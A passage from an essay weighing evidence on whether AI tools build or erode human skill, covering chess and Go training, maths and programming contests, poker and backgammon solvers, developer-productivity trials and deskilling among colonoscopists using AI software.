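Baptiste Serraille, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who volunteers for mathematics olympiads, is more worried. In *Rethinking Maths education* (2026), he writes that he often finishes an article or a lecture convinced that he has understood it, then fails at the easiest application and sees what he had missed. He fears that students with a chatbot can get through a whole sheet of exercises without doing any themselves, and so discover too late, or never, that their understanding is shallow.

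Serraille used to publish the solutions to his topology exercises a week after setting them. The exercises were not original, so a determined student could have found the answers with some work. A chatbot removes both the delay and the work. The chess-club trial by Poulidis and colleagues tested almost the same difference, and the students who could get the answer at once learned less. Serraille's fear is therefore reasonable, though he bases it on his own learning and his university teaching, not on olympiad results.

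Neither account includes a student who credits a medal to AI. Such students may well exist, but their opinions would be weak evidence, since most medallists also had years of coaching and practice on old problems.

### No experiment on contest students

There is apparently no controlled study of AI practice among contest students. The nearest evidence is the Turkish trial of chatbots in school mathematics, whose subjects were ordinary students learning a fixed syllabus with a teacher. An olympiad student spends hours on a single problem and often fails to solve it, so help could affect her quite differently. A small hint after two hours might help her learn from an evening that would otherwise teach her little, or it might remove the struggle that makes olympiad students good.

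An experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit students who plan to take the American Mathematics Competitions and randomly assign half of them to an AI tutor that gives no hints until the student has worked on a problem for a set time. The other half would get the same problems, with printed solutions available after the same delay. The supervised contest would serve as the final test at no extra cost, and its difficulty would not affect the comparison because both groups would take the same exam.

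Because 300,000 students enter each year, the researchers could easily find enough of them to detect even a small effect. They could not do this at the top level, because each country chooses its six IMO contestants from a training camp with at most a few dozen serious candidates.

### Papers that no longer show what their authors can do

Unlike students in an exam, research mathematicians have always been free to use outside help, such as books, colleagues and computers. Until recently, a paper with a hard new proof was still good evidence that at least one of its authors could find and understand such a proof, but it is no longer safe to assume this.

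Bradford mentions that AI has solved one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only after a former olympiad gold medallist prompted it. He takes the medallist's role as a reason not to overrate the AI, but the medallist's contribution could equally be overrated. The finished proof doesn't show how much the human contributed. To find out, someone would have to give the same model to people without medals and count how many of them got a proof.

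The change is easiest to see in theoretical computer science, where papers consist largely of proofs. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 edition. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers each. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

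The public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* had 1,665 papers in November 2026, compared with about 800 submissions for each of the conference's two previous editions. Measured by number of submissions, theorists became twice as productive in a year, despite a limit on how much each could submit, but hardly anyone would say they became twice as good at proving theorems. Some of the extra papers may come from people new to the field, and some from established researchers who now finish in a week what used to take them months.

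The new rules also make the number of submissions unreliable for later comparisons. If submissions fall in 2028, the cause could be the limit of five papers, authors' reluctance to put weak work on a public list under their own names, or a real decline in what people produce. FIDE's 2024 adjustment made chess ratings unreliable for comparisons over time in the same way.

The video is meant to assess the authors as well as the paper. It tests whether they understand the proof, which takes less skill than finding it. A club player can learn to explain why Stockfish's move wins without being able to find it at the board. An author can also rehearse an explanation with the same AI that wrote the proof, and nobody can interrupt a recorded video with a question.

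Hiring committees have the same difficulty, with more at stake for the candidates. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who blogs about the theory of computing, describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty. They urge committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The date separates papers that these faculty still accept as a record of ability from papers that they no longer do.

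This evidence doesn't show that researchers who work with AI are getting worse at mathematics. A doctoral student who works through twenty good AI-written proofs may learn faster than her supervisor did, as Go professionals seem to have learned from their programs. Her list of publications would look much the same if she had read none of the proofs. An examiner could find out more about her ability in an hour by giving her an unfamiliar problem to solve at a blackboard. But departments don't ask all their candidates the same questions or publish how well they answered, so even a department that has held such interviews for decades has no series of scores to compare the students of 2026 against.

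## Programming, poker, backgammon and medicine

Engines seem to have improved human play in chess and Go, but mathematics contests don't yet show whether similar gains will appear elsewhere. Three features of chess may explain its good results. Other fields lack some of these features, so comparing fields gives a rough test of that explanation.

An engine grades every move accurately enough for any human purpose, so players can find out within seconds where they went wrong. Games against a program are also free, so players can practice for as long as they have time. But tournaments ban engines, so players who rely on one in training instead of working out moves themselves are at a disadvantage when they compete.

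Go has all three features too, so chess and Go cannot show which of them matters. Other fields differ more:

| Field | Exact feedback | Tool banned in the final performance | Unlimited practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | On every move | Yes | Yes |
| Backgammon | On every move, nearly exact | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | Only for a simplified version of the hand | Yes, but hard to enforce online | Yes |
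| Contest programming | On the whole program | Yes, but hard to enforce online | Large archives of old problems |
| Colonoscopy | Only on what the doctor finds | No | No |

If the features matter, programs should have helped backgammon players about as much as chess players, and colonoscopists least. Comparing so few fields can't prove that the features matter, because the fields differ in many other ways, but it could provide evidence against the idea.

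### Backgammon

Backgammon players race their pieces around a board according to dice rolls, so the better player often loses a game. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best humans. Commercial programs using similar methods followed, and players could practise with them at home.

TD-Gammon changed how experts play some opening rolls. With a roll of 4-1, they used to leave a single piece on a valuable point, hoping to secure it on the next turn. The opponent can hit that piece with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, which sends it back to the start. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate the two pieces at the far end of the board. Tournament players came to agree that this was better after analysts had played the position out many times.

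Backgammon involves so much luck that results are a poor measure of skill, so players use error rates. A common version multiplies the average number of points lost per decision by 500, so someone who loses 0.01 points per decision scores 5, and lower is better. Enthusiasts have graded recorded matches from the 1970s and 1980s this way, and the leading players of that time generally made more and larger errors than today's.

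That comparison is informal and rests on the few old matches with written records. It also has no group of players unaffected by programs, because even those who never used one could have learned from books whose advice had been checked with a program. Backgammon fits the prediction, but it resembles chess too closely to show which feature matters.

### Poker

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so the best strategy usually mixes several actions. A solver is a program that computes a near-optimal strategy. The user enters the size of the pot, the cards each side might hold and the bet sizes allowed. The solver then adjusts both sides' strategies until neither side could gain much by changing only its own. The resulting strategy might be to bet with a certain hand 70 per cent of the time.

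A simple case shows what players can learn from this. Suppose a player bets B into a pot of P in the last round, holding either a certain winner or nothing. The opponent has to risk B to win P + B, so calling breaks even when the share of bluffs is

b = B / (P + 2B)

For a pot-sized bet, b is one-third, so a player can add five bluffs to every ten strong hands. For a bet twice that size, b is two-fifths, so the player can add nearly seven. The larger bet is more profitable in this position because the opponent cannot exploit the extra bluffs.

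When the program Libratus beat champions at two-player poker in 2017, one of the surprises was its use of overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), overbets were not part of top-level play at the time. Professionals now use them routinely.

It is harder to tell whether players have become better, because winnings only compare them with each other. If six equally good players study with solvers for a year and all improve greatly and equally, each can expect the same result as before, because their winnings still add up to zero, minus the fee that the site or casino takes.

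Luck also makes poker skill hard to measure. Suppose a player's results have a standard deviation of 90 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, which is realistic for online play. After 100,000 hands, the margin of error on the player's average would still be about 5.6 big blinds per 100 hands, which could hide a strong professional's entire advantage.

A solver could grade old poker hands as engines grade old Go games, but players who fold don't show their cards, so the public record is incomplete. The evidence from poker shows that players can learn a new style from a machine, but not how much their unaided skill has risen, so it can't confirm or refute the prediction.

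### Programming contests and their ratings

Programming contestants write programs to solve problems, and the contest site runs each program on hidden tests. The result is exact, but it covers the whole program, so it doesn't show which idea was missing. A chatbot can supply that idea, which may help the contestant learn or may spare them the work of finding it.

In competitive programming, AI overtook the best contestants only recently. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), under the same limits on time and submissions as the students. The best student scored 498.27. The gold cut-off fell from 438.3 in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026, so raw scores are hard to compare between years, as they are in the mathematics olympiad.

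Weaker models had already disrupted online contests. The Japanese site AtCoder runs contests at three main levels, called Beginner, Regular and Grand. In *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC*, issued with new rules in November 2024, AtCoder judged that AI's overall effect on ratings was not yet significant. It tightened its limits on AI use anyway because many users were unhappy. It exempted the Grand contests, for which it planned to choose only problems that AI could not solve.

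That plan lasted less than a year. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1* extended the ban to the harder division of the Regular contest, because models could now solve many of that division's easier problems. After Grand Contest 073, the series administrator, who posts as maroonrk, apologised to the participants and announced a ban for future contests. Grand Contest 073 still counted towards ratings, because its rules had not restricted AI.

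Since October 2025, according to AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*, contestants at all three levels may use AI only to translate the problem statement. The company gave up on permitting AI code completion because it could not clearly separate finishing a line of code from suggesting a solution. The rules do not apply to practice on past problems (AtCoder, 2025), so AI is allowed in training and banned in competition, as in chess. But AtCoder's contestants compete from home, and the company relies largely on their honesty.

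Codeforces, the dominant site for such contests, banned AI during contests on 14 September 2024. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, writes that the site cannot verify compliance and does not enforce the rule. Codeforces does remove some suspected cheats after a round. In *Goodbye 2025*, ink65536 (2026) reported moving up from place 3,141 to 3,017 after a round at the end of 2025, and concluded that more than 4 per cent of the top 3,000 had relied on AI. The change in rank implies that 124 of the people ahead of this user, just under 4 per cent, disappeared from the standings. Some of them may have shared code with each other instead of using AI, and the change doesn't show how many cheats remained.

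soullless (2025), in *Mass cheating using AI*, estimated that cheating had increased at least tenfold, but only from the standings of a single round. Um_nik, who coordinated a disputed round, wrote that no online contest can prevent cheating completely.

Cheats who open new accounts at low ratings also take rating points from honest contestants, as underrated children do in chess.

The problems may have changed as well. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) tracked the ratings that three AI models would have earned in successive rounds. All three ratings fell sharply in recent rounds, one by nearly 600 points. The paper suggests that problem setters may have started to write problems that exploit the models' weaknesses, to discourage cheating. Um_nik wrote that the site's rules for problem setters don't ask for this, though some may do so on their own.

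Online ratings since 2024 therefore cannot show whether contestants have become better at programming without AI. Supervised contests are more informative, as Bradford found in mathematics. Yao linked their results to practice records on Codeforces.

### Practice habits and supervised contests

Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred AI use from the practice submissions of 10,419 users between 2018 and 2025. Someone who pastes in AI solutions should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into one score.

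The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 5.9 percentage points more among users who entered programming contests after June 2021, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared, than among users who had entered in 2015–2018.

But AI is not the only possible cause. The groups' habits were already diverging before ChatGPT. The difference was also largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where AI should have helped most. Yao therefore describes the shift without attributing it to AI.

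Yao then compared this score with rating gains, separating users who had reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the IOI from those who had not. Both finals are supervised and held without AI. Among users who had reached neither final, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller; the average gain was 300 points. Among finalists, the score had no clear connection to rating gains.

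The difference between the two groups is barely statistically significant. It also depends on who is included. With looser requirements for recent activity, higher scores were associated with smaller gains among the finalists too.

Among 67 recent entrants who reached the ICPC final, those whose practice had moved further towards the AI pattern were in slightly more successful teams. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved by the team, compared with an average of 4.8.

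Yao proposes that qualifying rounds remove people who let AI do their practice, and that those who remain use it to practise better. This would explain all these results, but the effects are small, and the score may partly measure something other than AI use. Finalists also have coaches and teammates, so their habits on Codeforces may matter less.

### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment at the AI company Anthropic, so they did not have to infer AI use. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience.

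A randomly chosen half of the programmers had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. All the programmers had 35 minutes to do two tasks and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, that tested debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way the difference is large, at 0.74 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.3. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this could be due to chance.

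The gap was widest on debugging. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more about debugging.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
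| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that people chose their own way of using AI, so the differences in the table may be a selection effect rather than evidence of how best to use a chatbot. Groups of two to seven people are too small to rule that out.

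*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a supervised trial with the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised participants' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The trial had 211 participants, four times as many as Shen and Tamkin's. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, but they too had chosen how to use it, so other differences between participants may explain their larger gains.

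Shen and Tamkin's design probably encouraged people to let the AI do the work. Participants had to hurry and earned $150 whatever they scored, so they had little reason to prepare for a quiz without AI. The quiz came straight after the tasks and didn't involve writing code. The trial is good evidence that people learn less about a new tool when they rush through tasks with an AI assistant, but it doesn't show what happens to a programmer's general ability over several years.

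The pilot studies showed that unaided skill is hard to measure online. In the first one, 35 per cent of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then recruited people elsewhere and used screen recordings to check that they complied. An online study without such a check may be comparing two groups that both used AI.

Programmers get exact feedback when they run their code, and they can practise as much as they like, but most will still have AI at work. If people need a ban on AI to gain skill from practising with it, we would expect Shen and Tamkin's result. But their trial varied only access to AI, so it can't show that a ban would have helped.

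### Colonoscopists after they got used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Colonoscopy has none of the three features. A laboratory can confirm that a polyp was an adenoma, but doctors usually don't find out about the adenomas they missed. Hospitals introduce the software for permanent use, and every practice examination needs a patient.

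In a 2025 paper in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI software with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

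The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the study an early signal and lists its weaknesses. The study did not randomly assign doctors to get the software, the periods were short, and all the centres were in one country. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, or detection rates may vary with the season. The researchers adjusted for several known differences and the fall remained. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so they could not tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

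*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the AI software. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
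| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate was higher afterwards than before they had it, mostly because of a change in who did the examinations. Three doctors with below-average detection rates did 44 per cent of the group's examinations at the start but only 12 per cent at the end. Once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same afterwards as before (a ratio of 1.03, with a margin from 0.79 to 1.34).

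The experienced doctors did not measurably lose skill either. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software in other examinations at the time, and that the effect may fade once the software is gone. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. The Norwegian software never helped the experienced doctors, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which the Polish one counted if they were adenomas.

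The two studies may not disagree, since the true effect could be a modest loss in both countries. Among experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp without AI were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. In the Polish study, the ratio was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues that covered about three years. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after the software arrived, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. But doctors gain experience over three years with or without the software, and that could hide a loss of skill.

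Colonoscopy fits the prediction that a field without the three features should gain least. None of these studies shows that the software itself taught doctors to find more polyps unaided. It remains uncertain whether the software makes them worse.

### The argument for exams without AI

Some people think engines stay useful in training because tournaments ban them. No More Marking's *Three things chess can teach us about education* makes this case for schools. Chess players can use any technology at home, but they know they will have to play without it, so a player who studies a library of endgames has to memorise them. The essay argues that a supervised final exam without technology would give students the same reason to use technology to learn rather than to avoid learning. Contestants on Codeforces have made a similar case, including SirOcylder (2025), who wrote in *AI has ruined this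 contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants* that "practice rooms can embrace tools; contests cannot".

This is an argument, not a finding. Yao expresses the incentive as a formula. A learner will make the effort to practise properly if

V × Pr(pass) > κ

where V is what the qualification is worth to the learner, Pr(pass) is the chance of passing after practising properly, and κ is the cost of the effort. Yao assumes that someone who leaves all the practice to AI learns nothing and fails. Suppose a place in a final is worth $20,000 to a student and the practice costs her the equivalent of $2,000. She will practise properly if that gives her more than a 10 per cent chance of qualifying. A weaker student with a 2 per cent chance has no such reason, whatever the rules of the final. An exam that most students can pass if they work should motivate more of them than a contest for the elite.

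Yao's data don't show that a ban changes how people practise. Qualifying rounds may only select those who would have practised properly anyway. In that case, an exam without AI would help an employer or university identify who has the skill, but it wouldn't improve anyone's skill.

In the chess-club trial, students overused the help button even though tournaments ban such help, which suggests that a ban is not enough. The most motivated students lost the least, so a ban may work mainly for people who care about the result.

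No More Marking raises a different objection in its own essay, that education prepares people for life, where technology is allowed. How much this matters depends on the job. A colonoscopist has to notice the polyp that the software misses, and a programmer has to recognise when generated code is wrong, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap. An exam without AI tests part of what these jobs require, but for other jobs it may test a skill that nobody will need.

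Chess cannot settle the argument. Serious tournaments ban engines, so we can't observe how the same players would train if they could use engines in competition.

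## What players and other users say about their own improvement

Chess champions give mixed answers when interviewers ask how they train. Some top players credit engines with changing their game, while two of the best young players say they did much of their training without any.

### Magnus Carlsen, from 2011 to 2024

Carlsen has rejected the common description of him as a product of the computer age. In late 2011 Evgeny Atarov, of the Russian site ChessPro, asked him how much slower his development would have been without a computer. In the English version on Chess in Translation, Carlsen replied that the computer had no "fundamental influence" on him. He said that in his first few years he studied from books at a board and didn't even use a computer to look up old games.

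In June 2019 Carlsen said he had become "a very different player in terms of style" and named AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov as inspirations (Nielsen, 2019, *When Magnus met AlphaZero*). Nielsen, who led Carlsen's team of analysts, supports this with examples from his play. Like AlphaZero, Carlsen had begun to push the pawn at the edge of the board towards the opponent's king. He also castled on the side where his king had less shelter but more squares to move to.

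These games are public and the new style is visible in them, but they don't show that it made Carlsen stronger. In one of Nielsen's main examples, against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, Carlsen gave up a pawn for what Nielsen considers a strategically winning position, but the game was drawn. Carlsen has never beaten the rating he reached in 2014, three years before AlphaZero learned chess.

In a conversation transcribed in *Magnus Carlsen talks to Sal Khan* (McGourty, 2021), Carlsen told Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, that his understanding had been considerably worse five or six years earlier, though his results had not necessarily been worse. He thought that a player with less knowledge but more confidence in it can do better than one with too many ideas. He also called engines a "necessary evil" and said that some younger players had gaps in their grasp of the basics, partly because they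 grew up with a computer instead of a board.

Magnus Carlsen told Davies (2024), in *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen on how AI and tech are changing the game*, that AI tools had seemed to give a distinct advantage in late 2018 and early 2019, when players were still working out how to use them. By October 2024 his main reason for using AI was that his rivals did. Everybody now had the tools, he said, and anyone who did without them was "going to lag behind".

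These statements are compatible because they are about different things, namely his childhood, style, understanding and competitive position. But a writer could use Carlsen to support either side by quoting only the first or only the second.

The 2024 remark also explains why every professional can need a tool that raises nobody's rating. If two rivals are equally prepared, whichever one gives up the tool is at a disadvantage. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion from India, told Lichess that he used to assume any Soviet opponent was better prepared. Now, he said, a player who follows the engine in an unfamiliar opening is "60% of the way" there. He was talking about openings, where the Go studies also found most of the improvement.

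Kasparov has suggested a way engines could teach more than openings. In ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov* (2020), he says that AlphaZero's games showed Carlsen the value of moves he could have thought of but had never dared consider. If so, a player gains confidence in a whole type of move and can use it later in positions no engine has shown him. This is plausible, but Kasparov was describing Carlsen's improvement rather than his own.

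### Gukesh's training without engines

Gukesh, the defending world champion, is the best-known player to have trained without engines. The evidence supports this at least until he became a grandmaster in January 2019, aged 12 and 17 days short of the record for youngest grandmaster at the time. In ChessBase India's *What happened when Gukesh and Pragg visited Vishy Anand's home in Chennai*, he described visiting Anand on 5 February. Anand told him that he could continue without engines for now but would have to switch at some point. Gukesh said he usually played a quiet opening and so "didn't need to use much of engines", which means he may have used them a little. He also analysed his games afterwards without an engine.

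It is less clear how long Gukesh trained without engines. His coach, Vishnu Prasanna, discussed the practice in October 2022, when Gukesh was 16 and already among the world's top 20, but didn't say when he started using them. In ChessMood's *Deep Thoughts on Chess Improvement by Gukesh's coach GM Vishnu Prasanna*, he calls the rule "just an experiment" that no other student had accepted. He thinks it taught Gukesh how his own thinking worked and which positions suited him, and made him better at saving bad ones. His advice to others is more moderate. He says players should probably avoid engines until they are rated 2200, and that an engine does harm when they don't know why a move is a mistake. Prasanna's distrust of engines is partly personal, since he blames overusing them for part of his own decline as a player, according to Open's *D Gukesh*.

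Gukesh's case refutes the claim that a child today needs an engine to become a grandmaster at twelve, but it can't show that he became stronger because he avoided engines. He was the only student who accepted the rule, and he also differed from the others in ways that matter. Prasanna says that Gukesh trusted him completely and typically worked about ten hours a day. Gukesh was also exposed to what engines had taught other people, since his opponents prepared with them and Prasanna had been, in his own words, "an engine addict" as a player.

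### Sindarov's camps

Roman Vidonyak has trained Javokhir Sindarov since January 2025. In April 2026, about two days after Sindarov secured victory in the Candidates Tournament, Vidonyak told Shah (2026), in *Coach Roman Vidonyak*, that they had held nine camps of 10 to 14 days, working eight hours a day at a board without a computer or engine. He put the total at 140 or 160 days, but nine camps of 14 days make only 126. AKIpress (2026) quotes a slightly weaker version, in which they "typically" work without computers.

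Even 126 days is only about a quarter of the sixteen months, and Vidonyak did not describe how Sindarov trained on the other days. Engines also played a part in preparing the camps. Vidonyak, who has made about 40,000 exercises, insists that AI cannot choose the right ones for a student. But he told Shah that composing such precise exercises was very hard before engines existed, and that engines had "surely helped" him.

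Sindarov told the international chess federation, FIDE, that his team had prepared many opening lines before the tournament (*Javokhir Sindarov*). They very probably used engines to prepare them, if Carlsen is right that everybody does.

In the camps, the trainer uses an engine while the student works alone. This is similar to the alerts in the chess-club trial, where students had to find a move before they saw the answer.

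Sindarov gives a simpler reason for his progress: he now enjoys the work. Training used to bore him at times, and video games distracted him. In the camps he races other players to solve puzzles, and eight hours pass without his noticing. He also says he began to work much harder after the pandemic lockdown and after beating Alireza Firouzja at 15, years before he met Vidonyak. He may have improved because he did more chess, whether or not he used a computer.

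### Who gets interviewed

As of 30 November 2026, Sindarov led Gukesh by two points after six games of their title match, with eight still to play, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026). Both players are known for working without engines, but the match doesn't show that this method works. We know how they trained because they succeeded, and journalists seldom profile juniors who avoided engines and never got past a 2300 rating.

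Shah had reported on chess for ten years but had not heard of Vidonyak, a professional coach since 2011, until Sindarov's success. Anish Giri, who has also worked with Vidonyak, finished second to Sindarov in the Candidates Tournament, 1½ points behind. Vidonyak says Giri is older and perhaps lacks the time or energy to train as hard. That may be true, but if a coach can attribute any difference between his students to motivation, their results can't count as evidence against his method.

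Interviews with successful players can even favour the less effective training method. Suppose 900 gifted children train with engines and 100 without, and that avoiding engines doubles a child's chance of reaching the elite from 1 to 2 per cent. Nine engine users and two others would reach the elite. If they all credit their own training, nine of the eleven will credit engines.

Players and trainers also tend to credit whatever is new and easy to see. In FIDE's *Ruslan Scherbakov* (2018), the trainer says that everyone works on the computer and that the level of play has risen considerably. He adds in the same answer that players sleep less and have to work constantly. The extra hours of work could explain the rise just as well as the computers.

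### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Interviews with chess players can't be checked against a measurement of how engines affected them, but a trial with programmers allowed that kind of check. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without permission to use AI.

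| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The measured slowdown has a margin of error that runs from 2 to 39 per cent, according to Dubach's summary of METR's results on a personal blog. Even at the low end, AI slowed the developers down, yet they thought it had saved them 20 per cent of their time, despite having done some tasks with AI and some without.

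The slowdown in METR's first trial is out of date. In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (between 38 per cent less and 9 per cent more), and new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less (between 15 per cent less and 9 per cent more).

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider even these figures unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who joined.

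Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 20 per cent overall. If he keeps those four out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero. Becker and colleagues think that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that their data are very weak evidence of how much.

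METR has since tried a design that participants have no reason to refuse, because everyone gets AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned each person one of two models. People using the newer one, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. As in the chess-club trial, there was no group without AI, so the result can't show what either model adds to a person working alone.

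All of METR's trials measured performance with AI, so they don't directly show whether practice with AI raises unaided skill. A developer might finish slowly and still learn a great deal. But the first trial does weaken the assumption that experienced people can feel whether a tool helps them. The developers were wrong about time, which is easy to measure, and a gain in skill is harder to notice. The refusals also make it even less likely that chess champions would give up their engines for a trial on learning.

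### Feeling that one has learned

Learners have also misjudged their own learning. In the Turkish school trial by Bastani and colleagues, students with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had, while those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better.

An experiment without AI suggests a reason. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard taught physics students one topic by a polished lecture and another by having them work through problems in groups. The students learned more by working on problems but felt they had learned more from the lecture. Learners can easily mistake following a clear explanation for being able to do the work themselves. If chatbots have the same effect, learners will give the highest ratings to the tools that do the most work for them.

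People sometimes judge themselves correctly. Many of the chess-club members with the help button rightly felt that they had accomplished less. They could tell because they knew which moves the engine had supplied.

### Better questions to ask

A self-report is more useful when it includes details that someone else could check. It could say whether the learner tried first, as Bradford did before he asked GPT-6, and how much time the learner spent with the tool, preferably taken from the program's records. Even Vidonyak, a careful trainer, gave a total that did not match his own figures when he described the previous sixteen months.

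Interviewers seldom ask what the practice replaced. An hour with an engine could look harmful if it replaced an hour with a coach, but excellent if it replaced an hour of television. Sindarov's camps partly replaced video games, so we can't tell from his progress how the camps compare with eight hours a day of engine study.

The most useful thing to ask people is how well they performed without the tool, before and after practising with it. Vidonyak may already have some of this information for his own students. He grades each of them from C− to A+ on 17 skills, using thousands of positions, and currently puts Sindarov at about B. Dated grades for everyone he has trained, including those who dropped out, would be better evidence about his camps than an interview with the winner. For a fair test, he would need to use positions the students had not practised and have another trainer grade the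 answers.
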